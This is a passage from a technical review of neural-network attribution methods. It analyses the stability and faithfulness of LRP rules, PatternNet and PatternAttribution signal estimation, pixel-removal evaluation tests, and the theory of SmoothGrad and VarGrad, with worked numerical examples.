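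The network also affects how stable the heatmaps are. Weight decay alone raised the gradient's correlation from 0.32 to 0.45, and accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. The network in the second column of the table also has a smoother activation function and a penalty on curvature. Even with these changes, the gradient was less stable than LRP in the ordinary network.

The $z^+$-rule is stable partly because it uses only proportions. Doubling all the weights into a neuron doubles the gradient through it but leaves the $z^+$-rule's fractions unchanged. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) use this property in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* to show that if the output starts with a relevance of 1, every pixel's relevance under the $z^+$-rule lies between 0 and 1, however large the weights are. The corresponding bound for the gradient grows with the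 size of the weights in every layer.

For the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the bound is also independent of the weights, but the permitted range is $3 \cdot 4^{n-1}$ for $n$ layers. With 16 layers, the range exceeds three billion, so the bound is too loose to predict anything about a real heatmap. The bound for the $z^+$-rule is tight, but it limits only the size of a relevance value, so a pixel's share could still jump from 0 to 1.

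Binder and colleagues suggest that the same independence explains why LRP heatmaps react so little to randomised weights. If so, the high correlation of 0.91 is not entirely a merit. A $z^+$-rule heatmap is also nearly the same for different classes. A heatmap that depends little on what the upper layers compute will also change little when noise affects those layers. Dombrowski and colleagues did not measure faithfulness in this comparison.

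*Playing the network backward* reports how sensitive heatmaps are to input noise and how faithful they are for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the average and largest change in the heatmap over randomly perturbed copies of 200 images. The last column gives the output while the 20% of pixels with the highest relevance are being replaced, so a lower value means a more faithful heatmap.

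| Method | Average change | Largest change | Output during replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.92 | 1.29 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 0.60 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.34 | 0.46 | 6.43 |
| γ-rule | 0.22 | 0.30 | 6.64 |
| αβ-rule ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6.97 |

The gradient was the worst of these methods on every measure, so stability and faithfulness are partly correlated. Among the LRP methods, however, the more stable ones were less faithful. The αβ-rule was the most stable and least faithful of them, and its heatmap still resembled the original most closely after all the network's weights had been randomised.

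A heatmap may also fail to show changes in how relevance reaches the pixels. The same work treats the fractions in a propagation rule as probabilities, so that relevance takes random paths from the output to the pixels. The paths for clean and noisy images diverged steadily as Gaussian noise increased.

The paper also tests a rule that requires the researcher to specify the variance of the input noise. An extra forward pass then estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of each neuron's total. The neuron passes relevance on only if $\mu + \lambda s$ is positive, where $\lambda$ is negative. In the two-feature example, $\mu = 1$ and $s = \sqrt2\,\sigma$, so with $\lambda = -1$ the neuron drops out of the heatmap when $\sigma$ exceeds 0.71. Applied to the gradient on VGG-16, this approach had the smallest maximum change of all the methods tested, 0.28. It discounts neurons that noise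 could easily have switched on, but it does not remove noise from the output.

### Clean training and noisy brain recordings

Noise is a bigger problem in electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned large pretrained EEG models on clean recordings and added white noise at test time. They then compared attribution maps of the scalp for the two most accurate models, using AttnLRP for REVE and gradient × input for NeuroRVQ. AttnLRP was unusable for NeuroRVQ because some of that model's activations are only about 0.01, and dividing by them multiplied the relevance by roughly 100 in each of 12 blocks.

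At −5 decibels, the noise has about three times the power of the signal. The table compares the maps with the models' balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the classes:

| Task (chance level) | REVE, clean → noisy | NeuroRVQ, clean → noisy | Change in the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements (25%) | 69% → 30% | 69% → 26% | More diffuse, still centred on the motor area |
| Imagined movements (50%) | 83% → 59% | 81% → 60% | More diffuse, more relevance at the front |
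| Response to a visual stimulus (50%) | 83% → 60% | 84% → 54% | Still focused on the back of the head |
| Eyes open or closed (50%) | 80% → 65% | 86% → 80% | Little change |

NeuroRVQ's accuracy was close to chance for movements and visual responses, but its maps still highlighted the expected brain areas, so a plausible map is not evidence that the model can still do the task. The maps also look better than they would otherwise because Širca and colleagues included only correct predictions from the most confident quarter in each condition. As a result, the maps do not show what happens when noise causes an error. Širca and colleagues also averaged over many trials, which hides variation between individual maps, and judged the changes by eye. Because each model had its own attribution method, the maps cannot be used to tell which method handles noise better.

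### Noise in the training data

Simulated recordings allow a direct check, because the researcher knows where the signal is. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated signals that differed in timing, frequency or position on the scalp, and added noise at five levels, from about twice to about 200 times the signal's power. They report cross-validated accuracy for each level, which suggests that the networks trained on data as noisy as the test data. As noise increased, accuracy fell from over 99% to 74% for timing and from 98% to 42% for frequency, where guessing would give 25%. For position, it fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%.

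DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient × input located the signals in time and frequency most accurately. LRP used the ε-rule, and its results nearly matched those of gradient × input, as the theory predicts for ReLU networks. Saliency maps often found the signal too, but they looked much the same after the network had trained on random labels. GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, was among the best methods for position, but it deteriorated faster than the others at the highest noise levels.

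Gradient × input thus did well on very noisy data, even though the z-rule assumes noise-free data. The networks had presumably learned to filter out much of the noise, so the gradient was small where there was no signal. Some noise still gets through. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) describes a test on synthetic tables with 20 features, most of them pure noise. Gradient × input placed 30% of its total attribution on the noise features in one dataset and 54% in another. These features were not suppressors, so an ideal model would have ignored them.

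The methods rank similarly on real recordings, where the correct heatmap is unknown. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* compares seven methods on three EEG datasets. Gradient × input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP performed about equally well and beat randomly generated maps, but saliency maps did not beat random ones in most conditions. Even the better methods were inconsistent from one recording to the next.

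## Learning the signal direction from data

The a-rule of 2016 had been tested only on handwritten digits. A year later, Kindermans and colleagues developed the idea into PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods for large image classifiers. They also proposed a measure of how well a rule separates signal from distractor, which would let researchers choose root points by testing them on data instead of by convention.

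### What remains in the distractor

A signal estimator is a function $S$ that takes a neuron's input $x$ and returns an estimate of the input's signal. The remainder, $\hat d = x - S(x)$, is the estimated distractor and serves as the root point. The z-rule corresponds to $S(x) = x$, and the $w^2$-rule to $S(x) = \frac{w}{w^\top w}\,y$, where $y = w^\top x$ is the neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU.

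The true distractor has an output of zero, but so do infinitely many wrong estimates of it. Kindermans and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that nobody should be able to predict $y$ from the estimated distractor. If someone can, the estimator has missed part of the signal. Their quality measure is

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v \operatorname{corr}\big(w^\top x,\; v^\top (x - S(x))\big),$$

where $v$ can be any weight vector. Finding the best $v$ is a least-squares regression from the distractor to $y$. The measure is 1 if no weighted sum of the distractor's entries correlates with $y$, and 0 if one of them predicts $y$ perfectly.

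In the two-feature model, the input is $(s + d,\ d)$, the weights are $(1, -1)$ and the output is $s$. Suppose an estimator uses the direction $(1 + k,\ k)$. What remains is $d - ks$ in both features, so $\rho$ depends on how visible $ks$ is next to $d$. With a signal variance of 1, this gives:

| Assumed signal direction | $\rho$, distractor variance 4 | $\rho$, distractor variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
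| $(1, 0)$, the true direction | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.5, -0.5)$, the $w^2$-rule | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| $(3, 2)$ | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The $w^2$-rule gives half the relevance to the uninformative feature in both columns, yet its score rises to 0.95 because a strong distractor hides the leftover signal. The measure also cannot rule out the z-rule, which leaves no distractor, so there is nothing to predict $y$ from. Kindermans and colleagues left the z-rule's estimator out when they compared estimators by $\rho$.

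### Two patterns for a neuron with a ReLU

The correlation is zero for every $v$ exactly when $\operatorname{cov}[x, y] = \operatorname{cov}[S(x), y]$. If the signal is a fixed direction times the output, $S(x) = a y$, the solution is $a = \operatorname{cov}[x, y]/\operatorname{var}(y)$. Brain researchers already used this pattern for linear models.

A ReLU complicates this because training only has to make the weights cancel distractors when the neuron is active, and the data may look quite different when it is inactive. Suppose a neuron with weights $(1, -1)$ and weighted sum $y$ receives $(d + y,\ d)$ when $y$ is positive and $(d,\ d + |y|)$ when $y$ is negative, where the distractor $d$ averages zero. If positive and negative sums are equally common and equally large, the regression gives $a = (0.5, -0.5)$. But when the neuron is active, only the first input varies with the signal, so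 the right direction is $(1, 0)$.

The two-component estimator uses one pattern for each case:

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} a_+\, w^\top x & \text{if } w^\top x > 0,\\ a_-\, w^\top x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Let $\pi_+$ be the share of inputs with a positive total, and let $\mathbb{E}_+$ and $\mathbb{E}_-$ be averages over those inputs and over the rest. The covariance then splits into two parts:

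$$\operatorname{cov}[x, y] = \pi_+\big(\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big) + (1 - \pi_+)\big(\mathbb{E}_-[xy] - \mathbb{E}_-[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big).$$

The covariance between the signal and $y$ splits in the same way. Kindermans and colleagues require the two to match in each part separately. With $a_+ y$ as the signal, the positive part becomes

$$a_+\big(\mathbb{E}_+[y^2] - \mathbb{E}_+[y]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big) = \mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y].$$

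Since $y = w^\top x$, the bracket on the left is $w^\top$ times the right-hand side. Dividing by it gives

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}.$$

In the example, this is $(1, 0)$, which is correct. Kindermans and colleagues state that the formula reduces to the linear pattern when the relation between input and output is linear, but this holds only if the distractor averages zero. If the two-feature model has signals of −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often and a distractor that averages 2, the linear pattern is still $(1, 0)$, but $a_+$ is $(1.8, 0.8)$. This happens because the formula subtracts the mean of $y$ over all inputs rather than over the active ones. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so distractors in hidden layers will often have a positive mean.

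The measure $\rho$ doesn't detect this error. The estimated distractor is $d - 0.8|s|$ in both features, which contains information about the signal $s$. But $|s|$ has no linear correlation with $s$, so the estimator gets a perfect score of 1.

### A signal and a score

Both methods run an ordinary gradient computation with different numbers in place of the weights. If $r_j$ is the value arriving at neuron $j$, the value passed to input $i$ is

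$$r_i = \sum_{j\ \text{on}} a_{+,ij}\, r_j \quad \text{(PatternNet)}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ij}\, a_{+,ij}\, r_j \quad \text{(PatternAttribution)}.$$

Inactive neurons pass nothing back, so $a_-$ does not affect the result. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) therefore implements PatternAttribution as PatternNet with changed parameters.

PatternNet estimates the signal that the network detected, in the units of the input, and produces a colour image. PatternAttribution estimates how much each part of that signal contributed to the output, and produces a heatmap. For a neuron with weights $(2, -2)$, a signal direction of $(1, 0.5)$ and an output of 3, the signal is $(3, 1.5)$. The attribution is $(6, -3)$, which adds up to the output of 3. Its second entry is negative because the second input rises with the signal but has a negative weight.

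PatternNet can also highlight an input that PatternAttribution scores as zero. If a neuron has two identical inputs and uses only the first, its weights are $(1, 0)$ and its pattern is $(1, 1)$. PatternNet shows both inputs because both vary with the output. PatternAttribution gives the second a score of zero because its weight is zero.

PatternAttribution is deep Taylor decomposition with the root $x - a_+ y$. Like every rule of that form, it conserves relevance at each active neuron. But the root need not be a possible input. If the neuron with weights $(2, -2)$ receives $(2, 0.5)$ from a ReLU layer, it has output 3 and root $(-1, -1)$, which no ReLU layer can produce. PatternAttribution thus imposes a statistical requirement on roots instead of the original requirement that they be permitted inputs.

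Both methods estimate each neuron's pattern separately and then add up the results, so PatternNet overestimates the signal when neurons are redundant. Suppose two hidden neurons both copy a pixel of value $x$, and the output neuron averages them. Each copy varies one-for-one with the output, so the output neuron's pattern is $(1, 1)$ and PatternNet estimates the pixel's signal as $2x$. With ten copies, the estimate would be $10x$. PatternAttribution also multiplies the pattern by the weights, which are 0.5 here, and returns the correct total of $x$. Rescaling PatternNet's image for display does not correct the error if the network has many copies of one feature and few of another.

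### The experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues used a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, with 224 by 224 pixel images. They estimated the patterns on the first half of the training images, fitted $v$ on the second half and calculated $\rho$ on the 50,000 validation images. Estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs, compared with several days to train such a network. Measuring $\rho$ took about 24 hours per estimator, because every neuron needs its own $v$. Once the patterns are estimated, each heatmap takes one backward pass.

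The baseline, random directions, removed almost none of the correlation. The weight-based estimator removed some of it in the first layer, where filters and patterns seem similar, but was hardly better than random in the higher layers. The linear and two-component estimators did much better in every layer. They were about equally good in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the fully connected layers.

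By the definition of $\rho$, the linear estimator should have scored at least as high as the two-component estimator in every layer. A regression on $y$ leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with $y$, so the linear estimator scores 1 in every layer on the data used to fit it. Sampling error can lower its score on new images, but it should affect the two-component estimator more, because that estimator fits each pattern to fewer images. The gap would make sense if Kindermans and colleagues had correlated the distractor with the neuron's output after the ReLU, although they define $y$ as the total before it. In the example with two regimes, the linear estimator leaves a remainder of $d + 0.5|y|$, which is uncorrelated with $y$ but correlated with $\max(0, y)$.

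Their second experiment tested whole heatmaps. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, added up the relevance in each patch and ranked the patches from most to least relevant. In each of 100 steps, they replaced the next patch with its average colour and recorded the probability of the class the network had originally predicted. They judged a heatmap better if this probability fell faster. After the last step, they had replaced 8,100 pixels, about 16% of the image.

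The two-component estimator produced by far the fastest fall. The z-rule came next, slightly ahead of the weight-based estimator. The linear estimator beat only a random order of patches, despite its high $\rho$ in the convolutional layers. Its heatmaps looked dense, while those of the two-component estimator looked crisp.

A high $\rho$ in most layers is therefore not enough for a good result in the degradation test. The fully connected layers may cause the poor result, because the backward pass starts there and the layers it reaches afterwards cannot correct the errors. A network with two-component patterns in the fully connected layers and linear ones elsewhere would test this, but Kindermans and colleagues did not report such a combination. Errors can also accumulate across layers, which $\rho$ cannot measure because it evaluates one neuron at a time. If each of 16 layers misassigned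 10% of the relevance and no errors cancelled out, only about 19% would still be correctly assigned at the end.

### What a removed patch does to the network

The degradation test can mislead because a photograph with flat squares in it is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall for that reason rather than because the squares hide evidence. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates on VGG-16 that both effects lower the score when pixels are removed. The test's results can also depend on the value that replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which this choice changed the ranking of six attribution methods.

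Kindermans, Erhan and Kim soon made the same criticism themselves, with Hooker, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, trains a new network on the altered images so that it is familiar with them. But the accuracy is then measured on a different network from the one the heatmap explains, and the new network can learn to use redundant evidence. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that the scores depend partly on the structure of the data, and that ranking methods by these scores alone can be misleading.

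Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, reduced the problem in another way. Like Lee and Millan Arias later, they measured the area between the curves for removing the most and the least relevant tiles first. A method that merely finds disruptive tiles gains less from this test, because it must also identify tiles the network can do without. They used the original patterns for VGG-16. They also measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside a box around the object:

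| Method | Area, 8 × 8 tiles | Area, 14 × 14 tiles | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Saliency map | 0.326 | 0.362 | 0.393 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.399 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
| LRP with the $z^+$-rule | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.397 |
| GradCAM | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |

PatternAttribution performed about as well as SmoothGrad, which needs no patterns, and slightly worse than the $z^+$-rule. Kindermans and colleagues had not included the $z^+$-rule in their own test, so the large margin they found was over weaker methods.

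### Patterns and the upper layers

PatternAttribution is also one of the methods whose heatmaps hardly change with the class. Sixt and colleagues found that two random relevance vectors still aligned exponentially under it, though more slowly than under the $z^+$-rule. When they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, only the sign of the heatmap for one example image changed.

For PatternNet, they trace the convergence to the pattern formula. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, $a \propto \Sigma_x w$, which is one step of power iteration, a method for finding the direction in which data vary most. All the patterns in a layer are therefore pulled towards that direction. With the covariance matrix from the two-feature model,

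$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

neurons with the perpendicular weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have the linear patterns $(1, 0.8)$ and $(1, 1)$, which are only about six degrees apart. Sixt and colleagues add that this may even be desirable if the aim is to recover one common signal.

The argument does not apply to PatternAttribution. Multiplying the two patterns by their weights gives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are perpendicular again. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution's matrices must converge to rank one, and relied on measurements with a single set of patterns for VGG-16. Other patterns might behave differently, but on that network, learning the root points from data did not restore the information from the upper layers.

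Patterns are also specific to one set of weights and one kind of image. Schulz and colleagues left PatternAttribution out of their randomisation test because every change to the weights would have required new patterns. Even with the same weights, different images can cause errors, for example when the a-rule's regressions use noisier data than the network was trained on. Kindermans and colleagues tested their patterns on unseen images, but only from ImageNet.

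### Moving objects and hidden layers

Because each neuron's pattern is an average over many images, it should work best when the signal stays in the same place. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, Clark and colleagues found PatternNet and PatternAttribution strong on the linear task but weaker on most of the others. Both methods did worse when the shapes moved and rotated than when they stayed in place. They were the best of all the methods on the XOR task, partly because they tend to show both shapes even when only one is present, and XOR images always contain both. Gjølbye and colleagues cite the weak results as a reason for replacing the global pattern with PatternLocal's local one.

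More recent work uses patterns to find directions in hidden layers that represent concepts. One example in *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) is the concept of a band-aid in photographs of skin. The usual method trains a linear classifier to separate activations with and without the concept and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. Pahde and colleagues instead use the pattern, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

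They tested both on three datasets with artificial concepts, including skin photographs with inserted timestamps. They found the true direction using pairs of images with and without the concept, which probably favors a difference of averages. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, but the weights separated the groups better, as the theory predicts.

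Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, extend the signal-distractor model to many concepts at once and learn a filter and a pattern for each from unlabelled images. The filter measures how strongly a concept is present at each position. The pattern, combined with the network's weights for a class, shows how much the concept affects that class. Multiplying the two at each position gives a heatmap for each concept. The method recovered the true filters and patterns in synthetic data. In real networks, its concepts were often easier to interpret than those from standard ways of decomposing activations.

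## Averaging saliency maps over noisy copies of an image

PatternAttribution changes which part of the input counts as signal and requires many training images to do this. SmoothGrad addresses a different problem, the jaggedness of the gradient, and needs only the network and one image.

### The conjecture and the algorithm

Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the gradient fluctuates with changes to the image too small for a person to see, so its value at any one point is a poor guide to how the network responds to the picture. As evidence, they showed that the derivative changed sharply between two images that looked identical. Ordinary training does nothing to make derivatives vary smoothly.

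*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) gives some theoretical support. In plain feedforward ReLU networks, gradients look more and more like white noise as the number of layers grows. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers, greatly reduce the effect. The analysis covers networks with random starting weights, so it doesn't show how much of the effect remains after training.

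The algorithm has three steps:

1. Make $n$ copies of the image $x$ and add independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_k$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for each copy.
3. Average the $n$ gradients.

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Averaging over 50 copies takes 50 backward passes instead of one. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues display absolute values and cap those above the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Averaging also works with other gradient-based heatmaps, and they found that it made those from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation more coherent.

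### The gradient of a blurred score

Let $g_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E[S_c(x + \varepsilon)]$ be the average class score over all possible noisy copies. This is the original score function blurred by a Gaussian. Because differentiation and averaging can change places,

$$\nabla g_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E[\nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon)],$$

and the right-hand side is what SmoothGrad estimates. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, reach this result by writing the average as a convolution. The kinks of a ReLU network do no harm, since a noisy copy lands exactly on one with probability zero.

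The function $f(x) = x + 0.02\sin(100x)$ shows the effect of the blurring. It stays within 0.02 of the line $y = x$, but its slope is $1 + 2\cos(100x)$, which varies between −1 and 3. Averaging a cosine of frequency $k$ over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies it by $\exp(-k^2\sigma^2/2)$. With $\sigma = 0.03$ and $k = 100$, this factor is $\exp(-4.5) \approx 0.011$, so the averaged slope stays within about 0.02 of 1.

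Averaging can give a nonzero slope to a neuron that is off for the clean input. For example, the function $\max(0, x)$ has slope 0 at $x = -0.1$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ pushes the input above zero in 31% of the copies, where the slope is 1, so the averaged slope is 0.31. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) describe activations caused by noise as phantom activations, which open paths for the gradient that do not exist for the clean input.

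The same leak can also help. The function $\min(1, x)$ has a slope of 0 at $x = 1.1$ because the output has reached its ceiling. A saliency map would therefore assign zero to an input that is responsible for the whole output. Averaging the slope over noisy copies again gives 0.31.

The identity holds only for signed gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that taking absolute values before averaging breaks it. In the sine example, the average absolute slope is about 1.44, but the slope of the blurred function is about 1.

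### Sampling error

Averaging over $n$ copies gives only an estimate, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. In the sine example, the slope at a single noisy copy has a standard deviation of 1.41. With 50 copies the standard error is 0.2, about ten times the ripple that the blurring leaves. Reducing it to 0.02 would take 5,000 copies. In a heatmap this error varies from pixel to pixel, so averaging too few copies replaces the original grain with grain from sampling error.

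Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove a bound of this form in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of copies required. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so large images don't need many more copies than small ones.

### The evidence from 2017

Smilkov and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and on a small network for handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range seemed to best balance the map's sharpness with keeping the structure of the image, though the ideal level varied between images. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

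They then inspected a random sample of 200 images. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than plain saliency maps and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, but it often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. They could not explain this difference. For images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they scaled the two classes' maps to the same range and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best.

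All of this was judged by eye, and a viewer who expects the bright pixels to lie together on the object will prefer a smoother map even if the network relies on scattered pixels. Later removal tests by Schulz and colleagues and by Lee and Millan Arias also favoured SmoothGrad over the plain saliency map. These tests are better evidence, at least for what happens when blurred or flat patches replace parts of an image.

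Adding noise to the training images also made the saliency maps cleaner, even without averaging. Combining training noise with averaging over noisy copies gave the most coherent maps for both networks. This fits the linear model, in which random noise in the training data shrinks the weights and therefore the gradient.

### How much noise

Noise of 10 to 20% is plainly visible, and at least ten times as strong as the noise in the experiment that motivated the method. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found that it can push images across the decision boundary and that accuracy drops significantly. Using such strong noise fits poorly with the original conjecture, because if fluctuations over invisible distances were the only problem, invisible noise should be enough to remove them, as $\sigma = 0.03$ is in the sine example. Bykov and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad also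 includes gradients from the steep part of the score near the decision boundary, much as the average for $\min(1, x)$ includes the slope where $x < 1$.

The choice of $\sigma$ can reverse a heatmap's ranking. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.02\sin(100x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

at the origin, where the gradient is $(2, 0.5)$. With $\sigma = 0.03$ the averaged gradient is $(0.02, 0.5)$. The first input ranks higher for any $\sigma$ below about 0.017, and the second for any $\sigma$ above it. Both rankings are correct, because the first input matters more for very small changes and the second for larger ones.

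*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the general pattern in terms of frequency, meaning how quickly the score oscillates as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the image's detail is. Taking the gradient multiplies a wave by its frequency $k$, and averaging over noise of level $\sigma$ multiplies it by $\exp(-k^2\sigma^2/2)$. The product is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.03$, waves of equal height and frequencies of 1, 10, 33 and 100 contribute to the averaged gradient in the ratio 1 : 9.6 : 20 : 1.1. A map made at a single noise level therefore describes mainly the band of frequencies around $1/\sigma$.

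They propose either choosing the $\sigma$ whose band best matches the network's own frequencies or averaging maps over many values of $\sigma$, a method called SpectralLens. Both methods use squared gradients, and the theory behind the methods assumes that noise damps high frequencies in these too. But in the sine example, the squared slope averages about 3 at $\sigma = 0.03$ and stays there for any larger $\sigma$, because squares are never negative and cannot cancel. The formula does not explain why the matched $\sigma$ improved scores on Food101, a set of photographs of dishes.

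Another objection to SmoothGrad, from Zhou and colleagues, is that its noise pushes some pixel values outside the permitted range. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise, this happened to 12.62% of the values. Their method, AdaptGrad, scales each pixel's noise to the distance between its value and the nearer end of the range. At their recommended setting, the standard deviation of the noise is that distance divided by 2.24. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.22 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.045 for a pixel of 0.1, and zero for a black or white pixel.

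Zhou and colleagues report that this removes almost all the grain. But they define a method's "inherent noise" as the probability of leaving the permitted range, so AdaptGrad has less of it by construction, regardless of how its maps look. For an image of pure black and white pixels, AdaptGrad adds no noise and returns the plain saliency map.

Many researchers simply keep the original settings. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, for example, uses 10% noise and 50 copies.

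### A linear model fitted to the noisy copies

Agarwal and colleagues study a variant of LIME called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model by least squares, with no weighting or penalty. They prove that its coefficients and SmoothGrad's average are equal in expectation:

$$\mathbb E[\nabla f(a)] = \Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a)), \qquad a \sim \mathcal N(x, \Sigma).$$

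The right-hand side is the usual formula for least-squares coefficients. The equality follows from Stein's lemma, which converts the average gradient of a function under Gaussian noise into a covariance between the noise and the function's value. SmoothGrad's average can therefore be estimated from the function's outputs without computing gradients.

In practice, using gradients greatly reduces the number of copies needed. Without them, least squares needs more copies than inputs to have a unique solution, which means over 150,000 copies for an ImageNet photograph at the usual size. Agarwal and colleagues' sample-size bound for C-LIME accordingly grows with the number of inputs, not just its logarithm.

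The formula also shows that averaging does not correct for suppressor variables. A linear model has the same gradient at every noisy copy, so the two-feature model with weights $(1, -1)$ keeps the heatmap $(1, -1)$, even if the added noise has the same correlations as the data. With the covariance matrix from that example, $\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))$ is the pattern $(1, 0)$, but multiplying it by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the filter $(1, -1)$ again.

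Averaging does improve stability. Agarwal and colleagues show that the expected map changes with the input at a bounded rate, and that the bound is proportional to the largest gradient and to $1/\sigma$. For example, the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ flips from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ when the input moves from $(1, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1)$, but the averaged map with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes only from $(0.53, 0.47)$ to $(0.47, 0.53)$. At $(3, 1)$, far from where the gradient flips, the averaged map is still $(1, 0)$. Certified heatmaps build on the same kind of random smoothing.

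Their experiments used small networks on three tabular datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features. SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely with about 100 copies, and SmoothGrad's maps for neighbouring inputs became nearly identical with about 200. These networks had ELU activations, whose slope has no jump, so the results are little guide to how many copies a deep ReLU network for images would need.

### A series of higher derivatives

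Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, interpret the average differently. They expand the gradient at each noisy copy in a Taylor series around the clean image. The odd powers of the noise average to zero, which in one dimension leaves

$$\mathbb E[f'(x + \varepsilon)] = f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

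They see no term in this series that smooths the gradient, and conclude that SmoothGrad adds higher derivatives to the gradient rather than smoothing it.

The series still equals the blurred gradient wherever it converges to the average. At $x = 0$ in the sine example, the terms are $3 - 9 + 20.25 - 30.4 + 34.2 - \dots$, and they sum to 1.02, the averaged slope. The smoothing comes from the whole sum rather than any single term. The first few terms are useless as an approximation, since the first two add up to −6.

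The series fails for ReLU networks because the class score is linear within each region. Its higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the series reduces to the plain gradient. For $\max(0, x)$ at $x = -0.1$, the series gives 0 instead of 0.31. Seo and colleagues take the score after the softmax, which has higher derivatives within a region, but these still don't reflect the score beyond the region's edge.

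They acknowledge that most networks are not smooth, but reply that a smooth function can approximate a network arbitrarily closely. However, two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. For example, $x + 0.02\sin(100x)$ is always within 0.02 of $x$, but its slope is off by as much as 2, and its higher derivatives are off by even more. The more closely a smooth function approximates the kink of a ReLU, the larger its higher derivatives near the kink become.

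### Variance instead of the mean

VarGrad, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of each pixel's gradient. Seo and colleagues conclude from their series that this variance does not depend on the gradient at the original image. A simpler argument supports much of this claim and also works for ReLU networks. Adding a linear function to the score shifts each pixel's gradient by the same amount in every copy, so the variance stays the same.

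VarGrad therefore highlights pixels whose gradient varies across the noisy copies. For the linear score $2x_1 - x_2$, VarGrad is zero for both inputs, although they alone determine the output. For $\max(0, x)$ with $\sigma = 0.2$, VarGrad is 0.21 at $x = -0.1$, where the neuron is off, and practically zero at $x = 1$, where the neuron's output equals its input.

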